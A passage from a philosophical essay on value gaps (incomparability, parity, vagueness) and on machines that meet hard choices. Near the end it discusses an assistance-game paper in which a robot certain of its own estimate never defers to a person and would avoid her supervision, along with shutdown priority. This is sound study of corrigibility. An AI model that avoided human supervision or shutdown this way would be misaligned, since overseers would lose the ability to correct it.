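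Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, sets out the original proof, which has two steps. The first takes two options that form a gap, such as staying (S) and leaving by the safer route (L+), and ranks S above L+. By transitivity, S and anything better than it must then rank above L+ and anything worse than it. These additions cannot create a circle, because that would require L+ to have been better than S already, so the two would not have formed a gap. With finitely many options, we can repeat this step until no gap is left.

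With infinitely many options, filling gaps one at a time might never end, so the second step uses Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory equivalent to the axiom of choice. The lemma guarantees an extension of the order that cannot be extended further. This extension has no gaps, because the first step could fill any that remained, but the proof does not construct it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) gives a shorter proof from the compactness theorem of logic. By that theorem, a single ranking can meet infinitely many requirements if each finite set of them is met by some ranking. Each finite set involves only finitely many options, which we can rank by filling one gap at a time.

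We can fill any single gap in either direction. More generally, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if several options all form gaps with one another, we can rank them in any order and still complete the rest of the ordering. The mathematicians Dushnik and Miller used Szpilrajn's theorem to show that an ordering's completions all agree on exactly its original comparisons, because for every gap, one completion ranks the first option higher and another ranks the second higher. We can therefore always fill gaps consistently, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one completion to another.

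### Three completions for the pupil

The ordering of L, L+ and S contains one comparison, L+ over L, and two gaps. If we exclude ties, we can fill each gap in two ways, which gives four combinations. One of them ranks S above L+ and L above S, so it would put L above L+ and contradict the original comparison. The other three are completions:

| Completion, best first | Weight on the cause | Share of the range |
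|---|---|---|
| S, L+, L | 0.4 to 0.475 | 37.5% |
| L+, S, L | 0.475 to 0.5 | 12.5% |
| L+, L, S | 0.5 to 0.6 | 50% |

In Broome's two-day puzzle, Sartre's pupil made the combination of choices that fails. He could not have made both if he had followed one completion throughout.

No completion ranks L first. Any option that a completion ranks first is maximal, because a better option would still rank above it. Conversely, every maximal option ranks first in some completion, since we can fill all its gaps in its favour. For a single choice, Sen's rule therefore permits exactly the options that some completion ranks first.

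L beats S on half the range of weights but in only one of the three completions, so the shares do not match a count of the completions.

A completion can also keep every comparison and still be unreasonable. Suppose we add S+, the slightly better version of staying that scores (3.2, 7.2). The fixed comparisons are now L+ over L and S+ over S. There are six strict completions, but only four match the ranking at some weight from 0.4 to 0.6. One of the other two is S+, L+, L, S. It ranks staying above leaving when both are improved, and leaving above staying when neither is, even though the improvement adds 0.2 to each option's score at every weight. This ranking is consistent with both fixed comparisons, but it violates the conditional, true at every weight, that if S+ is better than L+, then S is better than L.

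### Picking, following and asserting

The pupil can use a completion such as S, L+, L in three ways. He can use it to make a single choice, staying today without settling anything about other choices. He can follow it as a standing policy, always staying rather than taking either route, and always taking the safer route when he has to leave. Or he can assert that it is the true ranking and staying really is better.

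Picking requires the least justification. In a chapter for Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome observes that rationality requires people to choose what they believe they ought to do but does not otherwise restrict their choice, so someone who does not believe that either option is better can still rationally pick one.

Rules for sharing donated livers show how following a completion differs from asserting it. Sharing livers over a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of such rules with American transplant records. One rule ranks all patients in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule ranks every pair of patients. The researchers recorded each rule's total deaths, regional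 differences in access and other results. They identified the rules that no other rule beat and left the choice among those to policymakers.

A hospital can follow such a rule without claiming that the penalty is the true rate of exchange between fairness and lives. But the people who choose the rule may face a gap between possible rules, because one may save more lives while another is fairer to remote regions.

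The table gives the verdict on each act for the three readings and for epistemicism.

| | Picking once | Following one completion | Asserting that it is the true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Permissible on Sen's rule | Permissible as a way of acting | False |
| Parity | Permissible, but on Chang's view not by coin flip | Permissible if one may have those preferences | False |
| Vagueness | Neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong | Not definitely wrong if the completion is a sharpening | Not determinately true |
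| Epistemicism | Permissible if no alternative has a higher expected value | Reasonable if it ranks options by expected value | True of one completion, but nobody can know which |

### When every ranking is false

If the gap is incomparability or parity, every completion contains a falsehood, because it ranks staying against leaving when no such ranking is true. The pupil would be wrong to tell a friend that staying is better, however carefully he chose his completion.

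On the incomparability reading, Sen's rule still lets a person pick either option. Chang reaches the same conclusion for a different reason in *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter about machines that make decisions for people. She argues that options that cannot be compared lie outside the scope of rational choice, so a person may select between them at random. Boot had noticed that Chang wavered on whether such choices are permissible, but in this chapter Chang says that they are.

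An agent may act in line with a completion, since a completion never ranks a worse option above a better one. Adopting the completion as their own preferences is a further step, which is never permissible if the options are incomparable in Rabinowicz's strict sense. Someone who had to choose between their mother's painful death and their father's might have to act on some rule, but should not come to prefer either death.

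When two options are on a par, it is permissible to prefer either one, so the pupil can fill the gap in his own preferences by coming to prefer staying. He still should not say that staying is better, because on Rabinowicz's account that would mean everyone in his position ought to prefer it.

In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Rabinowicz also places a condition he calls well-roundedness on people who leave such gaps open. If they could permissibly fill the gaps in their preferences, those preferences must be the common part of some set of permissible completions. This condition is stronger than Dushnik and Miller's result, which guarantees only that an ordering is the common part of all its completions, including unreasonable ones such as S+, L+, L, S.

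### Keeping to one sharpening

On the vagueness reading, the pupil can adopt a ranking without saying anything false, because whatever is determinately true is true on every sharpening, including the one he adopts. If he sets w at 0.45 and says that staying is better, he contradicts no determinate truth. But his claim is not determinately true either, so he would be wrong to add that staying is definitely better. His choice of 0.45 rather than 0.55 is arbitrary, since the meaning of "better" favours neither.

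Chang and Broome seem to disagree about whether he may act on this selection. According to Chang, when a vague concept leaves a matter indeterminate, a person may always settle it by arbitrarily making the concept more precise. Broome holds that vagueness in "better" makes permissibility vague too, so choosing S over L+ is neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong.

In some cases, only one choice is definitely permissible. If we add 0.8 to both of L's scores, leaving is definitely permissible, while staying is permissible only on the sharpening where the two options tie. But on Broome's view, there is no gap in which both choices are definitely permissible.

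Broome asks whether an act is right, given what is better, while Chang asks how to proceed when that question has no determinate answer. Andersson and Herlitz, citing an earlier paper by Broome, describe a rule for Chang's question. Under this rule, an option is a rational choice if it is at least as good as every alternative on at least one sharpening. When all three options are available, the pupil may therefore choose S or L+, but not L. His choice can be rational by that standard without being definitely permissible in Broome's sense.

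However, Chang's "always" is too strong when there is more than one choice. Suppose the pupil flips a fair coin on each day of the two-day puzzle. There is a one in four chance that he stays on the first day and takes the dangerous route on the second. No weight supports both choices, so it is definite that one of the two is wrong, although neither is definitely wrong. This cannot happen if he flips the coin once, to select a weight of 0.45 or 0.55, and uses that weight on both days. Chang's chapter for Andersson and Herlitz supports this restriction, since it treats switching between sharpenings as equivocation. Switching from 0.42 to 0.46 overnight would do no harm, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. Error becomes certain only when no single sharpening supports all of a person's choices.

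Some fixed policies are not sharpenings. Elson suggests that someone who has to sort borderline-bald men could adopt a policy of putting the tall ones in one pile and the rest in the other. Suppose the tall men go in the "bald" pile, and two borderline men are alike except that one is tall and has slightly more hair. The policy then counts the man with more hair as bald and the man with less hair as not bald, which no sharpening does. If the tall men go in the "not bald" pile, the same problem arises when the man who isn't tall has more hair.

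A rule that settles gaps by a second criterion can fail in a similar way, as Andersson and Herlitz show with an example about fruit. Suppose the pupil takes the cheaper option whenever neither is better, and the dangerous route costs least and the safer route most. He chooses L+ over L because it is better, L over S because it is cheaper, and S over L+ because it is cheaper. These choices form a circle, so the rule is not a completion. If he has all three options, he discards L because L+ is better, then stays because staying is cheaper than L+. If L+ is not available, he leaves by the dangerous route. Losing an option he would not have taken therefore changes his choice between the other two.

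### If there is a hidden ranking

An epistemicist who also believes the options are ranked thinks one completion is true. If the pupil asserts one at random, he may be right, but he has no grounds for it. He should treat the gap as uncertainty about w. If he has equal credence in every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, L+ has an expected value of 5.2, and L and S each have 5. He should then take the safer route if he can. Otherwise, he may flip a coin between staying and the dangerous route.

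This ranking by expected value is a completion with a tie, the same one that holds when w is exactly 0.5. The pupil should be almost certain that it is not the true ranking, because he assigns probability zero to w being exactly 0.5. So even someone who believes in a hidden ranking can have good reason to follow a completion without believing that it is the true ranking.

The result depends on how he spreads his credence. Suppose he is equally confident in every ratio of the cause's weight to care's from 2/3 to 3/2, which covers the same range of weights. L then has an expected value of about 5.05 and S of about 4.95, so the tie disappears. Epistemicism does not remove arbitrariness if he has no way to tell which of these ways of spreading his credence is correct.

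Chang also claims that it is always permissible to flip a coin under uncertainty, because it is like choosing between two black boxes. That is plausible if the pupil knows nothing about the boxes. But if he knows that L+ has a higher expected value than S, he loses 0.1 in expected value by flipping a coin instead of choosing L+.

### Coin flips and drifting

Chang accepts coin flips for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, but she holds that between options on a par it is "never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin". By "intrinsically" she means on the basis of how the options relate to each other. Her claim doesn't rule out flipping a coin for an extrinsic reason, as a pupil might to save time when their train is about to leave. Even so, it is hard to see why she forbids the coin flip but allows drifting.

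Suppose one student drifts into law school because it is the easiest path, and another enrols because a coin landed heads. The first student acts on a reason for studying law. But the second may also see good reasons for studying law, and use the coin only to decide whether to act on those or on the reasons for studying philosophy. The first student can't explain any better why he acted on the ease of law rather than the interest of philosophy. Both students have a reason to study law, but neither has a reason to choose it over philosophy.

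Chang could say that flipping a coin treats the options as interchangeable, which suits equal options but not options on a par. But people can flip a coin without believing the options are equal. Wang considers a coin toss unfitting for Sartre's pupil but entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, with Gaudí's architecture, and a cheaper one in Lisbon. Both choices involve gaps, so if Wang is right, the stakes explain our discomfort with the coin better than parity does.

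Another possible difference is that the drifter makes the choice himself, while the other student leaves it to a coin. This difference is real when the drifter at least notices what attracts him, but much smaller when he goes to law school to please his parents, which also counts as drifting. Drifting and flipping a coin therefore differ in how a person arrives at a choice, and this difference does not limit which option they may choose.

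Elson challenges the ban on coin flips with two versions of a university admissions case. Jess and John have one place left and two applicants, one whose test scores are about 5 per cent better and one who has volunteered somewhat more hours. In the first version, they are told to admit the best candidates. In the second, they must admit candidates with higher scores unless those candidates have done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering. The first version involves a gap in value, and the second a vague instruction. Elson thinks the instructions don't settle the choice in either version, so Jess and John have to choose arbitrarily.

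Elson also argues that if Jess and John agree that neither applicant is better, they cannot still disagree about who should get the place on merit, because any grounds of merit for admitting one applicant would make that applicant better. This is a good objection to the idea that they still have a ranking to find, but it does not rule out commitment. Jess could propose that the university commit itself to public service and admit the volunteer for that reason, without claiming that the volunteer was the better candidate all along. She would need the authority to commit the university, and without it she and John could only drift or choose arbitrarily.

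### One set of rankings, two interpretations

The mathematics of completions does not show which reading is right. Broome's account uses a set of sharpenings, and Rabinowicz's uses a set of permissible preference orderings. Rabinowicz explains in Andersson and Herlitz's volume that such orderings often arise because people may give different weights to the things that matter. For Sartre's pupil, the two accounts can therefore use the same set, with one ranking for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6. On both accounts, L+ is better than L because every ranking puts it higher, and S and L+ form a gap because the rankings order them differently.

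The accounts differ over compound sentences. Take the sentence "either L+ is better than S, or S is at least as good as L+":

- On the vagueness reading, we evaluate the whole sentence at each weight. At every w, either L+ is better than S or S is at least as good as L+, so the sentence is definitely true.
- On Rabinowicz's account, we evaluate each half across all the weights. It is false that L+ ranks above S at every w, and it is false that S ranks at least as high as L+ at every w. Both halves are false, so the sentence is false.

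The correct method depends on whether each ranking represents a meaning of "better" or a set of preferences that a reasonable person may have, so the set of rankings alone does not determine which method is correct.

A person's comparisons do not even determine which completions are admissible. The completions (S, L+, L) and (L+, L, S) agree only that L+ is above L, so these two are enough to reproduce the pupil's ordering. Mathematicians call the smallest number of completions that reproduces an ordering its dimension, which here is two. Someone who knew all the pupil's comparisons would still not know whether (L+, S, L) was admissible.

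Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, adds vagueness to the model of permissible preferences, in reply to Broome's view that vagueness leaves no room for other gaps. We can picture the result as a collection of sets of rankings, one set for each sharpening of "permissible". If every set contains only one complete ranking, all gaps are vagueness, as Broome believes. If there is only one set and it contains many rankings, "permissible" is precise and vagueness explains none of the gaps. Between these extremes, it can be vague where a hard gap begins and ends. The same framework can describe all these cases, so deciding between them requires an argument about value.

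### A fixed policy and the freedom to change direction

Chang values the freedom to change direction even at a loss, but nobody who keeps to one completion can exercise it. At w = 0.45 the pupil stays on both days, and at w = 0.55 he takes the safer route on the first day. The same holds for longer series of choices, because if each new option ranks at least as high as the one before it, the last cannot rank below the first. A completion therefore rules out normative leakage, and with it the changes of direction Chang wants to protect.

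Someone who follows a completion has an answer to every choice, as in Chang's Easy World. But in Easy World the values themselves determine the answers, whereas the pupil selects his own ranking and can give it up. If he changes w from 0.45 to 0.55 on the second day, he may take the dangerous route and accept the loss. Such a policy is close to a commitment, which Chang allows to constrain later choices and which a person can undo at any time. On the parity reading, then, a completion leaves his freedom intact if and only if he adopts it himself and can revise it.

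Revision is harder to defend on the vagueness reading. If the pupil sets w at 0.45 and stays, then sets w at 0.55 and leaves by the dangerous route, he definitely chose wrongly on one of the two days, though it is indefinite which. That would not lead Broome to forbid the second choice, because he thinks the first may have been the main mistake.

A narrower policy would leave the pupil more freedom. He would refuse any option worse than one he has already turned down, unless it is better than his current option. If he turned down the safer route in order to stay, he would refuse the dangerous one, but he could still leave by a route at least as good as the first. The exception covers cases where staying was plainly a mistake and even the dangerous route is better than staying. Elson objects that a similar restriction, which Chang once proposed, is unacceptably ad hoc without further argument,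 because choices between better, worse and equally good options need nothing like it. This objection is weaker against a policy than against a requirement of rationality, since wanting to avoid losses is reason enough to adopt a policy.

It also matters who selects the completion. Andersson and Herlitz discuss a patient who must choose between two treatments, one that adds more years of life and one that improves quality of life more. If the treatments form a gap with respect to health, a doctor with a duty to promote health can let the patient choose without neglecting that duty. A hospital could instead fix a rate of exchange between years and quality and rank the treatments for everyone. If it presented the rate as a policy, it would not be claiming anything false, but it would be making a choice it could have left to each patient.

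## Proposals for machines that meet hard choices

Chang wants machines to leave hard choices to people. In *Human in the Loop!* she accepts that machines will decide more and more on our behalf, since algorithms already choose what news people read and who qualifies for a mortgage. Engineers usually try to keep such systems in line with human values by letting a person, for example, cancel a decision or supply the weights in a formula. Chang instead proposes that the machine recognise when two options are on a par, then stop and wait for a person to choose.

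*The Parity Model*, a project page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes an attempt to build such a machine. Chang leads the project with the robotics researcher Nick Hawes, and the team includes Kit Fine, whose theory of vagueness Broome uses. They have a one-year grant from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, and work with simplified models. In their recruitment example, a system applies criteria that people have programmed and flags hard choices. The hiring committee then says which values matter most in that situation, and its answer settles the case and shapes the algorithm for later ones. The team is also making a prototype app around a language model. A user describes a choice, and the app judges whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks the user for commitments that could resolve it. The page reports no results yet.

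Suppose such a machine is advising Sartre's pupil. It finds staying (S) on a par with leaving by the safer route (L+), so it stops and asks him. If he commits to caring for his mother, it can rank S above leaving by either route from then on. When the safer route closes overnight, the machine will still advise him to stay, and he avoids the loss in Broome's two-day puzzle.

Chang does not think that a machine could answer for a person who faces a hard choice. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk Chang gave in February 2025, a machine may predict how a person would commit, but its values and the person's will diverge if the person never actually commits. This is puzzling, because if two options really are on a par, a machine that takes either one has not taken the worse. The interviewer in *Ruth Chang*, from the student newspaper Cherwell (2026),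 raised a similar doubt, suggesting that a machine that does not recognise parity would still decide well in most cases. Chang answered with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of these choices need be bad, and the child could rationally go along with them, but would give up some agency by doing so.

That is a good reason for people to keep such decisions, but it does not show that the machine has the wrong values. It concerns who decides, and it would apply almost as well if the parents' choices were slightly better than the child's own. Chang also told Cherwell that if engineers had built models that could not represent equality, we would obviously change them, and that we should do the same for parity. The comparison does not help her much, because a system that consistently ranks one of two equal options above the other never ends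 up with something worse than it could have had, and neither does a system that fills its gaps with a single completion.

The proposal assumes parity, since Chang would let a machine flip a coin in every other kind of case. But there are other reasons to ask a person. If the options are incomparable, the example of the parents still applies, although the pupil's answer would then be a bare choice that creates no new reason. If the gap is due to vagueness, someone has to choose a sharpening and keep to it, and the pupil is the obvious candidate. Asking him is least useful if there is a hidden ranking that he can see no better than the machine can. So it could still make sense for the machine to stop and ask if Chang's theory is wrong, but the claim that the pupil's answer makes one option better depends on that theory.

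### Two earlier attempts

Bryce Goodman had already applied Chang's theory to AI in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Goodman argues that machine learning always needs an objective function, which reduces the good and bad aspects of a result to one number and so cannot represent parity. Some researchers hope that machines will infer people's goals from their behaviour, but Goodman replies that a person may have no settled preference to infer before a hard choice, because they form one in choosing.

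Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that has to treat men and women fairly. One definition of fairness requires the same chance of a positive result for both sexes, while another requires only that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that several conditions of this kind generally cannot all hold at once, and concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par. The proof does not establish this, because two standards can conflict even when one is plainly better. Goodman would also need something like the small-improvement argument.

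The "hard limit" is only on who may choose the objective, since on Goodman's view people can commit to one definition of fairness and then build it into the system. The argument about single numbers works equally well if the gap is incomparability. If the gap is vagueness, a single score can express one sharpening but cannot show that there are others. If there is a hidden ranking, the right score exists and the difficulty is finding it.

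In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply parity to disputes among everyone with a stake in a system, rather than to one person's options. They also match three philosophical positions to existing ways of making AI safe, each of which they consider incomplete.

| Position | Corresponding view of values | Feedback it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a right answer, and we are unsure of it | Learning preferences from behaviour |
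| Incomparability in the world itself | No single scheme captures human values | Refusing an unsuitable system |
| Indeterminacy of language | Communities draw lines in different places | Checking that outcomes are equitable |

Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep channels open for all three kinds of feedback and for dissent. That advice is sensible whichever reading of gaps is right, but it does not help anyone recognise a gap, because stakeholders can disagree even when each has a complete ranking, and a single person can face a gap even when nobody disagrees. The third position also differs from that of Broome, who thinks "better" stays vague even among people who use the word in exactly the same way.

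### Scores and shortlists

Wang objects that neither Chang nor Goodman looks closely enough at how machines choose. Wang argues that current AI agents, unlike people, cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference, and calls this the Identification Problem.

Engineers have two basic ways to make a system pursue several objectives. One is to combine them into a weighted score, which leaves no room for gaps. The other, Pareto optimisation, produces a shortlist of options that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. In the numerical example, a shortlist drawn from L, L+ and S contains L+ and S, as Sen's rule would. But the shortlist does not show how its members compare. Each of the following pairs would appear on it in full if no other options were available:

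| Pair, with scores for the cause and for care | Admissible weights on the cause | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| L (7, 3) and S (3, 7) | 0.4 to 0.6 | A gap |
| L (7, 3) and S (3, 7) | 0.5 only | Equally good |
| L (7, 3) and a poor way of staying (3, 3.1) | 0.4 to 0.6 | L is better |

Wang illustrates the last point with a starker choice, between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If having the cake counts as an objective at all, neither option dominates the other, yet nobody would find the choice hard.

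We also cannot detect gaps by checking whether a model gives two options nearly equal probabilities. There may be a gap between them, but they may also be equally good, or the model may lack information. Wang argues that training a language model on a written set of principles does not help either, because the training process has already settled the trade-offs between the principles.

A language model can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is only playing the part of someone who decides, and has no wish of its own to see Gaudí's buildings in Barcelona or to save money in Lisbon. This reply is less convincing for an agent that goes on to book the flight, since its output then determines where the traveller goes. Even if we don't call that choosing, it matters whether the agent detected a gap.

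Wang gives three reasons why the problem matters. The first and most important is that it blocks attempts to give a machine human values. Experts on ethics might all agree about which values count and also agree that several exact weightings are permissible, and a system with one set of weights would not reflect that view. The second is that we would distrust Sartre's pupil if he found his choice easy, and may distrust a machine for the same reason. The third is that data on people's choices do not show why they made them. Someone who picks Lisbon may already prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it through deliberation. Offering people an "incommensurable" button would help only if they could tell a gap from a tie or from their own ignorance, and Wang doubts that most people can.

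The point about trust is the weakest of these. As Wang acknowledges, people have long relied on ordinary software that never treats a choice as hard. We might reasonably distrust a person who felt no conflict between his mother and his country, because that would suggest he did not care about one of them, but a planning program's lack of conflict gives us no such reason for distrust.

### An ensemble that reports disagreement

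Wang suggests a system could detect gaps by using several scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the system ranks it first. If every model scores the options equally, the system reports a tie. If the models' rankings differ, it reports a hard choice. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings of a person's options to the members of a jury.

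Two models are enough for the pupil's case. One could weight the national cause at 0.45 and the other at 0.55.

| Pair | Scores at 0.45 | Scores at 0.55 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| L+ and L | 5.0 and 4.8 | 5.4 and 5.2 | L+ is better |
| L and S | 4.8 and 5.2 | 5.2 and 4.8 | Hard choice |
| L+ and S | 5.0 and 5.2 | 5.4 and 4.8 | Hard choice |

The system ranks the safer route above the dangerous one, and the improvement from L to L+ does not settle the choice between leaving and staying, so the system passes the small-improvement test. Wang offers the ensemble as a conceptual possibility, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

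The result depends on which models the designers include. If the weights are 0.48 and 0.55, both models rank L+ above S (5.12 to 5.08 and 5.4 to 4.8), so the system reports a clear preference. Designers of an ensemble must therefore choose the range of permissible weights, and that choice is a value judgment that cannot be derived from the models.

Ties are a bigger difficulty. When there are two goods, models with different weights can all score two options as tied only if the options have the same score on each good. The shopper who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges values an apple at exactly 1.5 oranges. If one model sets the value at 1.4 oranges and another at 1.6, they will rank the options differently, and the system will report a hard choice that she does not face. It would report her indifference correctly only if every model used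 her exact rate of exchange, so the designers would already need to know that her preferences have no gap here.

The ensemble also gives no way to tell a gap from ignorance. Engineers already use groups of models to represent uncertainty about the right answer, and those groups disagree in the same way. Wang replies that methods for uncertainty rest on the assumption that there is one correct set of weights, whereas the ensemble rests on the assumption that there is none. But that is a difference in what the designers believe about the weights, and the system's output could be identical in both cases. Wang makes the same objection to measuring hesitation.

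This makes the ensemble easy to adapt to other readings. Wang treats each model as a permissible set of priorities, which fits Rabinowicz's account of parity. Broome could treat the same models as sharpenings of "better" and take their disagreement to mean that neither option is definitely better. On both views, the report of a gap is correct. If there is a hidden ranking, the models are competing guesses about it, and the system should average their scores or look for more evidence. The ensemble fits worst with incomparability in Rabinowicz's strict sense, because each model would then contain a preference that nobody ought to have.

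### After a machine has found a gap

If the ensemble works and reports that L+ and S form a gap, the system could refer the choice to a person, pick at random, or form a preference of its own. Wang uses "resolve" only for the last of these. An agent resolves a hard choice when it deliberates, comes to have a preference where it had none, and changes its own ends in doing so. Wang claims that no known AI agent can do this as people do, and calls this inability the Resolution Problem.

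Some systems can already modify the reward they pursue. Wang replies that they do so within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes, whereas humans do not usually revise their aims under anyone's authority. Wang presents this as a fact about current technology, citing expert opinion. The contrast is partly a matter of degree, since upbringing and culture also shape how people revise their aims, often for someone else's purposes.

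Even if a machine could resolve hard choices, we might not want it to. A system that can change its own goals might change them for the worse, and its decisions would become harder to explain. People may also want to decide some trade-offs themselves. On the other side, Wang suggests that a random choice partly releases an agent from responsibility, because the choice no longer follows from its internal states. If we ever hold AI agents accountable for such decisions, they may have to resolve hard choices rather than pick at random. But a judge who decided a case by tossing a coin would still be accountable for doing so, so this argument for giving machines more autonomy is not strong.

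Random picking has a more practical fault, since a system that tosses a coin for each choice can suffer the loss in Broome's two-day puzzle. Like the pupil, the system can avoid this by tossing one coin to choose a scoring model and then using that model for both choices. This would not count as resolution in Wang's sense, but it prevents the loss without letting the system revise its goals.

Chang proposes that machines refer hard choices to humans, and Wang objects that this often fails in practice. A self-driving car chooses a path at every time step, and many of those choices could involve a gap between safety and progress. Handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create new dangers. The same may be true in automated trading, healthcare and war. Wang thinks the case for recognising gaps is strongest where a system decides slowly or rarely.

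Chang could reply that people can commit themselves in advance. The hiring committee in the Oxford project does something like this when its answer changes the algorithm for later cases, and a car's owners could also decide beforehand how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. However, a car that follows such a policy never needs to stop and ask, so this reply keeps the human commitment but drops the idea that the machine should halt at a hard choice. It also leaves open whose commitment should count, since a driver's commitment to arriving sooner gives pedestrians no reason to accept more risk.

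Wang also objects that Chang does not say what kind of AI she means, and that she assumes machines ought to face hard choices because people do. Wang also thinks it is a mistake to apply a theory of practical reasons to systems that do not respond to reasons. A car that always slows down for pedestrians ranks the options correctly, but on Wang's view it does not act for a reason. This last objection matters less than it seems to, because Chang's proposal only requires the machine to detect that the person's reasons favour neither option, and leaves the person to respond to those reasons.

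### Learning a person's gaps

The systems described so far start from weights that somebody has chosen. In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues ask what happens when a machine instead has to learn a person's values from her preferences. They use an assistance game, in which a robot tries to achieve whatever the person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can carry out an action at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.

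An example shows why uncertainty makes the robot defer. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 5 to the person, and that when the robot defers she makes the better choice 90 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain that its action is worth 6, acting at once yields 6 and deferring yields 5.9, because she might wrongly stop it. Now suppose instead that the action is equally likely to be worth 8 or 4. Acting at once still yields 6 on average, but deferring yields 6.3, because she will usually stop the action when it is worth only 4. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a person who sometimes errs. In their 1,000 simulations, in which robots learned from 30 noisy preferences, the robot that used only a single best estimate never deferred.

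The person's preferences can have gaps when she has two utility functions, for example one for the national cause and one for her mother's care. If she must choose between S and L, she may reverse her choice, as an annotator might, because her weight on the cause shifts from 0.48 to 0.52. A robot that treats the reversal as an error and is certain of its own estimate will avoid her supervision, although the reversal is not irrational. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her say that neither option is better, and let the robot compare results on each utility function separately. They prove that neither acting at once nor doing nothing then dominates deferring to a rational person.

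This result is weaker than the paper's title, which says that AI safety requires incomplete preferences. An action can be undominated without being the one the robot should take. Suppose the robot proposes L and the person will otherwise stay. Acting at once gives (7, 3), while deferring leaves her with (3, 7), because she allows a change only if it is better. Neither outcome dominates the other, so the theorem allows the robot to act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot stays undecided and takes no action in such cases. This policy is cautious, but it is an additional rule, and keeping the robot under supervision depends largely on it. A robot with complete preferences may also defer if it is uncertain enough, so incomplete preferences are not the only way to get deference. The paper's solution to the problem of shutting a robot down relies instead on giving the shutdown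 command strict priority over every other task.

The paper also shows that a machine can learn gaps. In one example, a program learned two hidden utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options, in which the simulated person could select more than one option. This counts against any claim that machines must treat preferences as complete. But the method assumes that no two options have exactly the same utility, so when the person selects two options together, the program always treats this as a conflict rather than a tie.

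Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this kind of conflict from a failure of discernment, in which a person has one utility function but cannot tell apart options whose values are very close. The two look the same in a single choice, and slightly improving one option may not reveal which is present, because the person may still be unable to tell the options apart.

The paper uses the term incomparability, but its model requires only several rankings that disagree. These could be the separate values of someone who, like Raz, thinks that nothing ranks the options overall, or they could be permissible preferences or sharpenings. Broome would add that the person is sometimes at fault. If she makes both of the pupil's choices in the two-day puzzle, the robot is right to classify this as a mistake. If there is a hidden ranking, she has one true utility function, and the robot needs only the uncertainty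 described in the first half of the argument.

### Can language models tell gaps from ties?

An app like the one in the Oxford project would need a language model that can detect gaps. The closest evidence comes from *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B on questions that a list of preferences leaves open. Suppose someone ranks four items A, B, C and D, in that order. The ranking does not settle whether she would prefer A and D together or B and C together, since neither bundle is better item by item. In almost every such case, all four models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20.

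The models made different errors when the list itself was only a partial order. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer that the list did not support. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B stopped searching too soon and declared items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. A multiple-choice format that included "not enough information" helped Gemini but led Claude to choose that answer even when the list settled the question. Letting the models write code did not help with the bundles, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

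Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models notice missing information, not whether they notice a gap in value. The person in the example may have a complete ranking of bundles that nobody has written down. Still, a model that invents a ranking without saying so when information is missing may well do the same when no ranking exists. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

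Studies of models' own judgments are harder to interpret. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), Google's Gemini Flash models and Microsoft's Phi-4 expressed no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their responses. Such a response could mean that the two are equally important, that neither outranks the other, or that the model is unsure.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) comes closer to Wang's ensemble. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. No single utility function, however noisy, could explain the cycles in their choices, and a mixture of several orderings predicted new choices better than a single ordering. These orderings need not correspond to members of the ensemble, though, because a model can switch between orderings even when comparing city populations,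 which have a correct order and so leave no gap in value.

Circular choices do not show that a model lacks a coherent view of value either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity, on the ground that a model can treat some options as worse than others only if an ordering can represent its decisions. But forced choices can be circular even when the underlying ordering is not, as the pupil's were when he settled gaps by price.

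A more direct experiment would give a model the small-improvement test, with separate answers for "equally good", "neither is better and they are not equal" and "I cannot tell". Wang holds that behaviour alone cannot identify a gap. It cannot distinguish a gap from ignorance, but the response to a small improvement can still distinguish a gap from a tie. The experiment would need new examples, because a model trained on philosophical texts could repeat from memory that Sartre's pupil faced a hard choice.
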